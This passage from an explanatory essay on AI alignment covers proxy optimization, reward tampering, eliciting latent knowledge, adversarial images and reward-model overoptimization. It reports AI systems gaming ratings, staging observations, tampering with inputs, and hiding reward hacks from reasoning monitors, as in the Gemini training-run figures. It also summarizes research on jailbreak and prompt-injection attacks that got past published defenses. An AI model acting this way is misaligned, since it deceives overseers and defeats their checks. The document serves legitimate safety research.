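where Ĥ(o) is how happy the families believe the residents are after seeing o. If its goal is the *latent value*, it maximizes

E[H(s) | a].

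Suppose the AI has three plans, with these invented results:

| Plan | Smile score R | Families' estimate Ĥ | Actual happiness H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same stock picture of grinning faces every week | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Stage varied, believable scenes for the camera | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Hire more nurses | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The AI hires the nurses only if it maximizes happiness itself. If it maximizes smiles, it sends the stock picture, even though no family would believe it. If it maximizes the families' estimate of happiness, it stages the scenes.

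The families' estimates would be a good target if the families knew which plan the AI had chosen and understood its consequences as well as the AI did. Their estimates would then be right on average, so E[Ĥ(o) | a] would equal E[H(s) | a], and the AI could raise the average estimate only by making the residents happier. Staging the photographs can raise the estimates without making the residents happier because the families take the photographs for ordinary snapshots.

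### Atrocities that stay out of the news

An AI can end up with the wrong target even if it is trying to learn what people want. *The Pointers Problem* opens with an AI that shows Wentworth pictures from different possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Wentworth would prefer a world without it, but he doesn't notice it in the pictures, so he ranks that world about the same as one with no genocide. Pictures from a few other worlds include mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, and he ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that he mostly wants to avoid worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and if it optimizes for that, it will try to keep killings out of the news.

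Nobody in this example lies, and the AI has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the rankings. It has learned Ĥ, the value as Wentworth estimates it from pictures, and more rankings of the same kind would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

An obvious repair is to leave out the pictures. The AI could list the actions open to it and ask the person to rank those. The person would then favor the action with the highest

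E_person[H(s) | a],

where the subscript means that the expectation rests on the person's own beliefs about what the action would lead to. Wentworth grants that this might work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate world model and unlimited computing power, who knew exactly where the AI's actions fitted into that model. Real people can't work out all the effects of what a powerful AI might do, and some of their beliefs about those effects are false. Some actions may not fit into their picture of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Someone choosing between two trade policies could easily pick the one that leads to the genocide, because nothing in its description suggests a genocide.

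The AI could also watch what people do instead of asking them, but people act on their estimates too. Their behavior also doesn't show how much they value things they can't affect. Wentworth cares about the happiness of people his choices will never reach, so his choices can't show how much he cares. This seldom matters in everyday decisions, because the options differ in only a few ways and a person can ignore the rest of the world. But an AI that could reorganize whole countries would have options that differ in many ways at once.

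### Predictable errors in human ratings

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their outputs. Yudkowsky has argued that raters make predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts their mistakes. Anything that perfectly maximized the ratings would seek out the cases that people overrate.

In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a slight bias in a known direction would be catastrophic. The other replies that the word "bias" misleadingly suggests ratings that are only a little off, when they can be spectacularly wrong in some regions. An approximate value function would do no harm if it were approximately right everywhere. Everyday examples of bad ratings are fairly mild. Waiting in line may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the memory of it, so a rating given a week later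 will be too generous. Experiments on learned models of human ratings give better evidence about how such errors grow as optimization gets stronger.

This second participant expects a trained AI to have a roughly human concept of happiness but to pursue high ratings anyway, because pursuing ratings earns more reward during training whenever the two goals call for different actions. What the AI would later do depends on how it represents the rating process. If it thinks of raters as people who look at snapshots of certain places, it will perfect those places and do whatever it likes with the rest of the universe. If it thinks of the actual raters in their building, it might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button.

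The questioner objects that trainers would severely punish an AI that did this to simulated people. The reply is that an AI with a detailed model of its training would leave the simulated people alone because the real raters would mark it down. By the same reasoning, it would choose the suits once it could reach the real raters.

The questioner hopes that the AI will learn simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, before it understands the rating process. For this to work, the AI has to generalize by the right amount. It should learn from examples of stabbing and shooting not to harm people's bodies in any way, without treating every example as a clue about the raters. How far a real system would generalize is an empirical question, and the answer may change as systems get better at modeling their own training.

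### Agents that can alter their own inputs

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had already studied an idealized case of optimizing observations in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a program between the agent's surroundings and its senses. The agent can write this program itself, so it can let observations through unchanged or replace them with any others.

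Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of ideal agent. A reward-seeking agent uses the box to give itself the highest possible reward. An agent with a goal defined by its observations gives itself observations that show the goal achieved, and an agent that seeks to predict its next observation gives itself monotonous ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

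Daniel Dewey proposed a partial remedy in *Learning What to Value* (2011). His "observation-utility maximizer" contains a function U that scores whole histories of actions and observations. When it considers a future in which it has tampered with U, it scores that future with the U it has now, so tampering looks pointless. Dewey then let the agent be uncertain about U. For each possible history h, it works out how likely each candidate function is, given that history, and it chooses the action that maximizes

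Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

This protects the function but not its inputs. A care-home AI with a fixed preference for photographs of people smiling would have no reason to change that preference, but it would have a strong reason to stage the photographs. Because the history includes the AI's own actions, designers could write a U that penalizes staging, but it would cover only the kinds of staging they had thought of.

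Hibbard went further in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), proposing to define an AI's goals over its learned model of the world. The agent infers this model from its history and computes utility from the model's state, so a care-home AI designed this way would gain nothing from photographs it knew it had staged. Hibbard acknowledged that the method relies on assumptions about the environment and will not work in every possible one, because designers can only describe what the agent should look for before it has learned anything, and the agent must match their descriptions to structures in the model it later learns. He still expected the method to work for agents that humans design to act in the physical world.

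In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna separated these two kinds of cheating more systematically. They used diagrams of which quantities influence which to find where an agent has an incentive to interfere. In their main example, an agent earns reward for collecting diamonds and not rocks. It could change the reward function so that rocks count, or corrupt the function's inputs so that rocks register as diamonds. Letting the agent judge its plans by its current reward function removes the incentive to change the function, much as in Dewey's design. Applying the function to the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations removes the incentive to corrupt the inputs, because an agent that has disguised a rock still believes it is a rock. But someone then has to find "diamond" among the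 agent's beliefs, which may be stored as a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret.

### Pointing at what people mean

Demski described the general difficulty as finding "stable pointers" to human values. In his posts of that name, which began in 2017, he divided *wireheading*, or gaining reward by interfering with its source, into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that an AI might tamper with its own reward, and Dewey's design deals with that. The hard problem is that an AI built to satisfy people might change the people. For example, the care-home AI could persuade its residents to want very little.

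One answer is for the AI to serve only people's current values, so that it gains nothing by altering their later ones. Its goal would then keep changing as people changed, and it could undo its own work. It could instead serve the values people had when they switched it on, but it might then resist anyone who later wanted to correct it. Both answers also assume that the AI has identified the right values.

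Demski took up Wentworth's problem in 2021. He imagined that people think of depression as a single hidden condition, while an AI's better model contains many interacting causes and symptoms but no such condition. An AI trying to help could go wrong by persuading people that depression had been cured, or by using their cruder model and treating depression badly. Demski suggested that the AI use models that people have good reason to think track the truth about what they care about. Checking whether the AI's estimates agree with people's own would be the wrong test, because the AI could pass it by fooling them. People can reasonably trust someone else's judgment above their own, as a patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to say how depressed they are.

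Wentworth and Demski disagreed about how to match up the models. Wentworth thought there was probably a general method for finding what a human variable corresponds to, which would return an error in cases like the ghosts instead of a wrong answer. Demski thought nobody should impose a method from outside, because people have their own views about how to proceed when a concept fails. People revise their concepts fairly often, so his proposal has examples to learn from. But it also makes the AI depend on a second learned concept, of what people would regard as a good revision.

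### Eliciting what a model knows

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why it is difficult to learn what is going on by asking an AI, even one with an accurate picture of the world. In its example, an AI controls a vault that contains a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another part searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to a human. The search might favor a sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, because that helps it predict what the camera shows.

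ARC proposed adding a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on cases where humans know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents about the diamond.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and reports that.

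These correspond to the latent value and the person's estimate in the care-home example. They agree wherever people judge correctly, and those are the only cases with reliable labels. If a theft were well disguised, the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

ARC looked for a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case, but kept finding counterexamples to its ideas. One idea was to favor simpler reporters, which would help if the predictor already had a variable for the diamond. But if the predictor represented the world very differently from us, translating accurately could be more complicated than imitating a person's reasoning.

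Christiano later described mechanistic anomaly detection, a method that avoids translation. Developers would record the internal mechanisms that lead the predictor to predict an image of a diamond in ordinary cases, and raise an alarm when a different mechanism produces that prediction. A picture of a diamond placed in front of the camera would trigger the alarm, but a harmless, unfamiliar situation might trigger it too.

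Alex Mallen and colleagues studied the problem in real language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy, by a standard measure, between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging because the probe often found the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

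Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model answered as if it knew the user was a woman but denied knowing this when asked. Several techniques helped an automated auditor guess the secrets, including simply writing the opening words of the model's reply.

In both experiments, the researchers had planted the knowledge and knew the right answers, and the facts were easy for people to understand. In ARC's harder case, no human can check the answer, and the AI's knowledge may not take a form that people would recognize.

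### A measured case at Google

A gap between what developers observe and what a model does has already appeared in training. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of a *reward hack*, a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. If training also puts pressure on the reasoning itself, a model may learn to change what it writes without changing how it behaves. To estimate this effect, Google analyzed a small existing training run that had applied such pressure.

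Training pressure made the model's reasoning look better. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), language about hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

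If the 26% figure is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were about 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the written reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning alone would have seen an improvement.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence. It's unclear whether the pressure also caused the extra shortcuts, since models may learn more of them during training anyway. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. The result didn't require a model that planned to deceive anyone, because if mentioning a shortcut lowered the score, training would make such mentions rarer whether or not the shortcuts became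 rarer too.

### A latent target can still be the wrong one

If the model's score had depended on whether it really took a shortcut, staying silent about it would not have raised the score. Likewise, an AI that aims at a latent variable gains nothing by changing only what is observed. Staging photographs changes o but does not make the residents happier, so it does not raise E[H(s) | a]. The AI even has a reason to keep its cameras accurate, since it needs good information to make the residents happier. Aiming at a latent variable is also what protects Hibbard's agents and Everitt and colleagues' belief-based rewards.

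But nobody can give an AI H itself. In practice it would maximize

E[A(s) | a],

where A is the variable that its designers, or its training, picked out of its own world model. The five steps then apply to A, even though the AI isn't deceiving itself about the states it pursues. The care-home AI might decide that heavily sedated residents count as happy, as Soares's first AI did with its prisoners. Its photographs would then be perfectly accurate.

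In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, the participants worry less about this failure than about AIs pursuing ratings. The participant who expects AIs to pursue ratings thinks an AI that really planned for a human-like concept of happiness might turn out all right, though other difficulties would remain. The questioner suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy people might be enough to rule out any error that matters.

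The questioner would be content for an AI to fill the world with emulations, copies of human minds that run on computers, as long as the emulations were having fun. But the questioner would be horrified if the copies only acted as if they were having fun and none of them were conscious. In every ordinary example of a happy person, the person is conscious and also has a biological brain, so the AI could not learn which of the two matters even from a trillion more examples of that kind.

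## Images that fool classifiers as evidence

Nobody can build the world that an AI would score highest for happiness and ask the people in it whether they are happy. But researchers can run a much smaller version of this experiment with pictures, by doing the kind of search Carlsmith considered, for the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like. The classifier's "cat" score is the AI variable, people's judgment of what the picture shows stands in for the human concept, and ordinary photographs are the familiar states.

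### Changing the image instead of the network

An image classifier is usually a neural network that turns an image's pixel values into one raw score for each class, such as "cat" or "starfish". A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the correct labels get high probabilities.

To optimize an image, researchers freeze the weights and adjust the pixels. For each pixel, they calculate how much the score would rise if the pixel's value rose slightly. They then move every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and repeat:

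x ← x + η ∇S(x),

where x is the list of pixel values, S(x) is the score, ∇S(x) is the list of calculated effects and η is a small step size. This method is called gradient ascent.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from real photographs. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give a photograph x a wrong label l of their choice. In practice they minimized

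c|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is high when the network thinks l unlikely, and c sets the cost of a large change. They called the results *adversarial examples*. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average change was about 0.0065.

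Random changes to an image do much less damage than optimized ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Optimized changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the optimized images also fooled other networks. Digits altered to fool one network caused errors about 20% of the time in a smaller one, whereas somewhat larger random noise caused none.

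Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that images can fool networks because networks add up their inputs in a largely linear way. A 256-by-256 color image contains 196,608 numbers. If they all have equal weight in a linear score, changing each by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score has the same effect as changing a single number by about 197, yet no one would notice the change in any one pixel.

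Adversarial examples show that a network can make mistakes on inputs very close to familiar ones. But the searches that find them look for an image that gets the wrong label while staying close to a photograph. The argument about extreme states concerns a search that only maximizes a score, with no limit on how far it can move from familiar states.

### Images built to score high

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search on two networks. One was a version of AlexNet trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The other was trained on 60,000 examples to read handwritten digits and had an error rate below 1%.

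Their main method imitated natural selection. A program kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. The new image replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. The procedure did not reward images for looking strange to people.

The researchers tried two kinds of image. In the first, every pixel had its own value, which started out random. In the second, a formula computed each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used such formulas to breed pictures of recognizable objects by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's labels for these pictures were often correct. The formulas could therefore produce images that both people and networks recognized, which is what the researchers hoped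 for.

| Network | Kind of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Most of the images were unrecognizable, and the supposed digits looked nothing like handwriting. On ImageNet, the images with separately set pixels mostly did not score high, but they reached at least 99% for 45 classes. The images generated by formulas scored about as well as natural photographs do. Gradient ascent produced a third kind of image, which was also mostly unrecognizable, and the network classified these images with 99.99% confidence.

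The formula images often contained some feature of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one element, and erasing some of the copies often slightly lowered the network's confidence. Extra copies therefore often raised its confidence, much as each additional smiley face would raise the score of an AI that counted smiles.

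Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that such networks learn only to tell classes apart. They divide up all possible images, and the region they assign to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that contains photographs of starfish. An image in the assigned region that is far from the border with any other class gets a high score even if it looks nothing like a starfish. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model that also learned how likely an image was to occur would be harder to fool, because it could discount very unlikely images.

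This experiment parallels the five steps more closely than adversarial examples do, because the search optimized only the score. But in step 4 the optimizer favors bad states, whereas here real photographs scored about as well as the fooling images. The search probably found unrecognizable images because they far outnumber recognizable ones.

Retraining on fooling images made the ImageNet network harder to fool, but not the digit network. Nguyen and colleagues added the images to the training data as a new class, retrained each network and ran evolution again. After 15 rounds, the digit network was as easy to fool as before, even though a quarter of its training images were by then fooling images. For the ImageNet network, a single round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognize the style of the formulas. It also put 45 of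 70 pictures from the breeding website into the new class, so images made by another method might still have fooled it.

Combining networks didn't solve the problem either. Images evolved to raise the average score of three networks still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### The most cat-like image

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, used machine learning's success with images to question a standard argument for pessimism. According to that argument, human values are complex and fragile, so a future built on a slightly wrong description of them would be almost worthless. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, she noted that the usual illustrations involve a person writing a description by hand and leaving out something essential, such as consciousness. Someone describing a face this way might forget the nostrils. A modern system that learned from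 pictures of faces would make much smaller errors, and she expected the same of a system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples.

Grace also thought that a lot depended on whether an AI took over the world suddenly. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting them, and the outcome would depend on whether the corrections kept up. Corporations and political processes already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and law and social pressure restrain them. She considered the size of these effects an empirical question. One commenter objected that any maximizer would find bugs in its model of human morality and exploit them.

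In another comment, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that adversarial examples prove human and machine concepts can differ dramatically, but that perhaps only an adversary would ever find the differences. In that case, an AI that simply pursued its own concept of the good might do fine. To test this, he suggested looking at the image that most strongly triggers a classifier's "cat" output. If it looked like a cat to people, then by analogy a machine's perfect utopia would probably be pretty good too. He wondered whether existing research had already shown the opposite.

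The research he had in mind was *Feature Visualization* (2017), which explains how to find out what part of a network responds to by optimizing an image to activate it. Without constraints, the result is mostly noise and fine repeating patterns. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the part genuinely detects tends to appear, but the noise still dominates.

Researchers get recognizable images by adding constraints. They can penalize sharp differences between neighboring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, which favors patterns that still score well after these changes. They can also train a second model on real images and search only among the images it can produce. This last method gives the most realistic results, but it makes it hard to tell which features came from the network under study.

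The constraints matter for Kokotajlo's test because they supply knowledge the classifier may lack, such as the fact that a cat moved slightly to the left is still a cat. Grace's comparison with faces has a similar weakness. Programs that generate lifelike faces learn what faces are typically like and produce faces like those. They don't search for the most face-like image possible, so their success doesn't show that such a search would produce a face.

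### Classifiers that resist attack

Researchers can also leave the search alone and change how the classifier learns. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on labeled photographs. *Adversarial training* minimizes the loss on the worst version of each photograph that an attacker could make with a small change:

E[max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ, y)],

where x is a photograph, y is its label and Δ is the set of allowed changes, usually ones that people would barely notice.

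Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, optimized images to activate individual features in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The images from ordinary networks tended to look meaningless. Those from adversarially trained networks showed easily recognizable patterns with no constraint on the search, whether it began from a photograph or from random noise. The benefit of adversarial training extended far beyond the small image changes used in training.

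Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust classifier to generate pictures. For each class, they drew a rough starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that class, then changed it to raise the class score while staying within a fixed distance of the start. The pictures were varied and realistic, even though the ImageNet classifier was right only 45% of the time. Smoothing, a related technique, uses random noise to make a classifier robust to small adversarial changes. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) found that optimizing images against a classifier smoothed with a lot of noise tended to produce one coherent object, while using little noise tended to produce scattered parts of an object.

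The image that an ordinary classifier scores highest as a cat usually doesn't look like a cat, but the one a robust classifier scores highest often does. Santurkar and colleagues' search gives only a partial answer, because it stayed near an image that already had typical colors for its class. An unrestricted search might find a higher-scoring image that looks much stranger.

Santurkar and colleagues' evaluation also shows how optimized images can mislead a second measure. The Inception Score uses another network to rate generated pictures, and it is higher when that network classifies them confidently. On ImageNet, their pictures scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN, the best generator in the comparison. But they did much worse on a measure that compares generated pictures statistically with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explained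 that their pictures were essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks.

### Testing people and networks on the same images

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) examines which images a network treats as equivalent, whereas the experiments above look at images that score high. *Metamers* are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity at one stage of a network as a natural image did. They then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories.

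People could recognize metamers made from a network's early stages, but their performance fell close to chance at the latest stages for all ten standard image networks in the study. The networks classified these late-stage images as easily as the originals. Two networks that recognized spoken words gave similar results, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise. The procedure did not push the images toward high scores or deliberately make them look odd. Vast numbers of unrecognizable images must therefore be equivalent to a real one for such a network, and an optimizer that used the network to score its results would not favor the real one.

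Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable, but never as recognizable as natural images. Among adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attack better did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. This makes sense because a network can resist attack perfectly, giving the same label to images that look the same to people, and still give that label to images that look like noise.

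Other networks also usually failed to recognize these metamers, so Feather and colleagues concluded that much of the gap comes from quirks of individual networks. A second network could therefore catch many images that fool the first. It helps less when a search targets both networks, as Nguyen and colleagues found with their average of three networks.

In *Controversial stimuli* (2020), Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte optimized images so that different networks would classify them differently, then asked people what the images showed. No network fully matched the human judgments, but networks that also modeled which images are likely to occur predicted them better than networks that had only learned to assign labels. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of fooling images.

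*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes designed to fool networks also biased human choices. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate a machine's label, even for images that looked like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak, and that it fell to near chance after the researchers controlled for factors such as which labels people could choose from. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as color. A person can also guess that a machine will label red stitching "baseball" without seeing a baseball, so anticipating the label doesn't show that they see the image the same way.

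### From pictures to the world

These experiments support steps 2 and 4 of the argument. Networks whose labels for new photographs matched people's gave high scores to images that people rejected, and simple searches found such images even though no one was trying to find them. This happened across several network designs and training methods. Whether it would happen to an AI's concept of happiness depends on how similar the two cases are.

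One difference is that a classifier's input is a picture and not a state of the world. Even so, the network's mistake does not come from missing information, because fooling images don't convince people who have only the same picture to go on. The families who received staged photographs from the care home also couldn't look behind the pictures, but they were fooled because the photographs looked convincing.

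A more serious difference is that a search over pixels can set each one independently, while an AI has to bring about states by physical means. Many of the delicate patterns that fool networks may be impossible to build, or may not last if built. Images improve when researchers shift them about, which suggests that such limits could help. But Nguyen and colleagues' formulas restricted the search to regular patterns, and on ImageNet these fooled the network more often than noise did. A commenter on Arbital's entry argued that adversarial examples and Goodhart's Curse are largely the same problem, which arises when a network scores high-level features of an input with very many dimensions. A full description of the world has far more dimensions than a picture.

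Kokotajlo's hope that only an adversary would find the bad cases is hard to reconcile with the fooling images. Szegedy and colleagues searched for images that the network would mislabel, but Nguyen and colleagues evolved their images without that aim. Their evolution did, however, optimize directly for the network's score, and an AI that formed its plans in some other way might never run such a search against its own concepts.

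The 99.99% figures are also less impressive than they seem. Softmax divides all the probability among the available classes, so a network with no "none of these" option has to choose one. A high probability for "starfish" means "starfish" scored far above the other 999 classes, and a person who had to pick from the same list might choose it too. *Feature Visualization* points out that the easiest way to raise such a probability is often to make the alternatives less likely. But softmax can't fully explain the fooling images, because optimizing a single internal neuron, which involves no choice between classes, also produces noise.

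The best-known experiments used very old networks. The version of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues fooled got 42.6% of photographs wrong on its first guess. Still, five of Feather and colleagues' ten standard image networks had learned from larger datasets, and their late-stage metamers were unrecognizable too. Across 26 networks, those that coped better with unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not have more recognizable metamers. Adversarial training clearly made metamers more recognizable, but general improvements in performance did not. Networks also remain vulnerable to small changes, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

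Language models have a similar weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defenses against prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules or obeying an outsider's instructions. Most of the defenses had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. These were deliberate attacks, so they are weaker evidence about extreme states than the fooling images are. But they show the same gap between a system's performance on a fixed set of tests and its performance when a search adapts to it.

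## What happens when learned models of preference are optimized hard

Attackers search for high scores on a learned measure to make language models misbehave, but developers also do it routinely to make the models useful. They want answers that people like, and people can't grade every answer a model writes during training. So developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's judgments, and then optimize the first model's answers for a high predicted score. This score is an AI variable, like the A in the five steps. Researchers can increase the optimization gradually and see when the answers stop improving.

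### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then adjust a neural network that gives each answer a score r, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

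Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people actually made.

Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more likely. An answer that the original model would almost never have written can become common this way.

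Best-of-n is a convenient measure of optimization power because the researcher sets n. By Yudkowsky's measure, picking the best of 60,000 answers takes about 16 bits. Researchers in this field usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, if no two answers tie, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

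This is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

### A model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how answer quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Asking people would have taken a huge number of judgments, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For each pair of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices, optimized a language model against each one, and checked the results with the gold model.

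The small model's score is the proxy, and the gold score represents the human value. But the gold model is also a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment measures how far one neural network departs from another and can't detect errors that both share.

As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average score is set to zero, the gold score closely followed these curves:

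- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if the score peaked at n = 20, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 10,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

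One sample question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small reward model, the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The gold model therefore also scored the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. Individual questions are noisier than the averages, but this one shows that the gold score, which these experiments treat as the true score, can be wrong too.

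Gao and colleagues attributed the α term partly to regressional Goodhart. Normally distributed noise would only slow the rise in the gold score, so they thought the fall was mostly due to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might learn that longer is better without limit. In other experiments, they had seen language models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They didn't think their models were capable enough for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

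### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. More data helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

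Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, again studied the effect of the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each to select the best of n answers, for n up to 8,192. For each reward model, they recorded the largest gain in the gold score at any n.

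In their theoretical model, this gain can't exceed

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true scores, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising pM from a thousand to a million raises this limit by only about 38%. The theory may be too pessimistic about real reward models, because it assumes that learning the value of one answer reveals nothing about the value of others.

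Still, the measured gains grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. A curve based on the square root of log M fitted the results for the smallest reward model closely (R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). Log M without the square root did nearly as well (0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. More data lets developers optimize harder before quality falls, but each further gain takes many times more data.

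### Why the location of an error matters

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, worked out an example small enough to calculate exactly. It has no language model, only five possible answers and two flawed proxies:

| Answer | Starting probability | True score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
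| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is close to the true score on the three common answers and far too high on the two rare ones. Best-of-n selection with this proxy gives these averages:

| Answers compared | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

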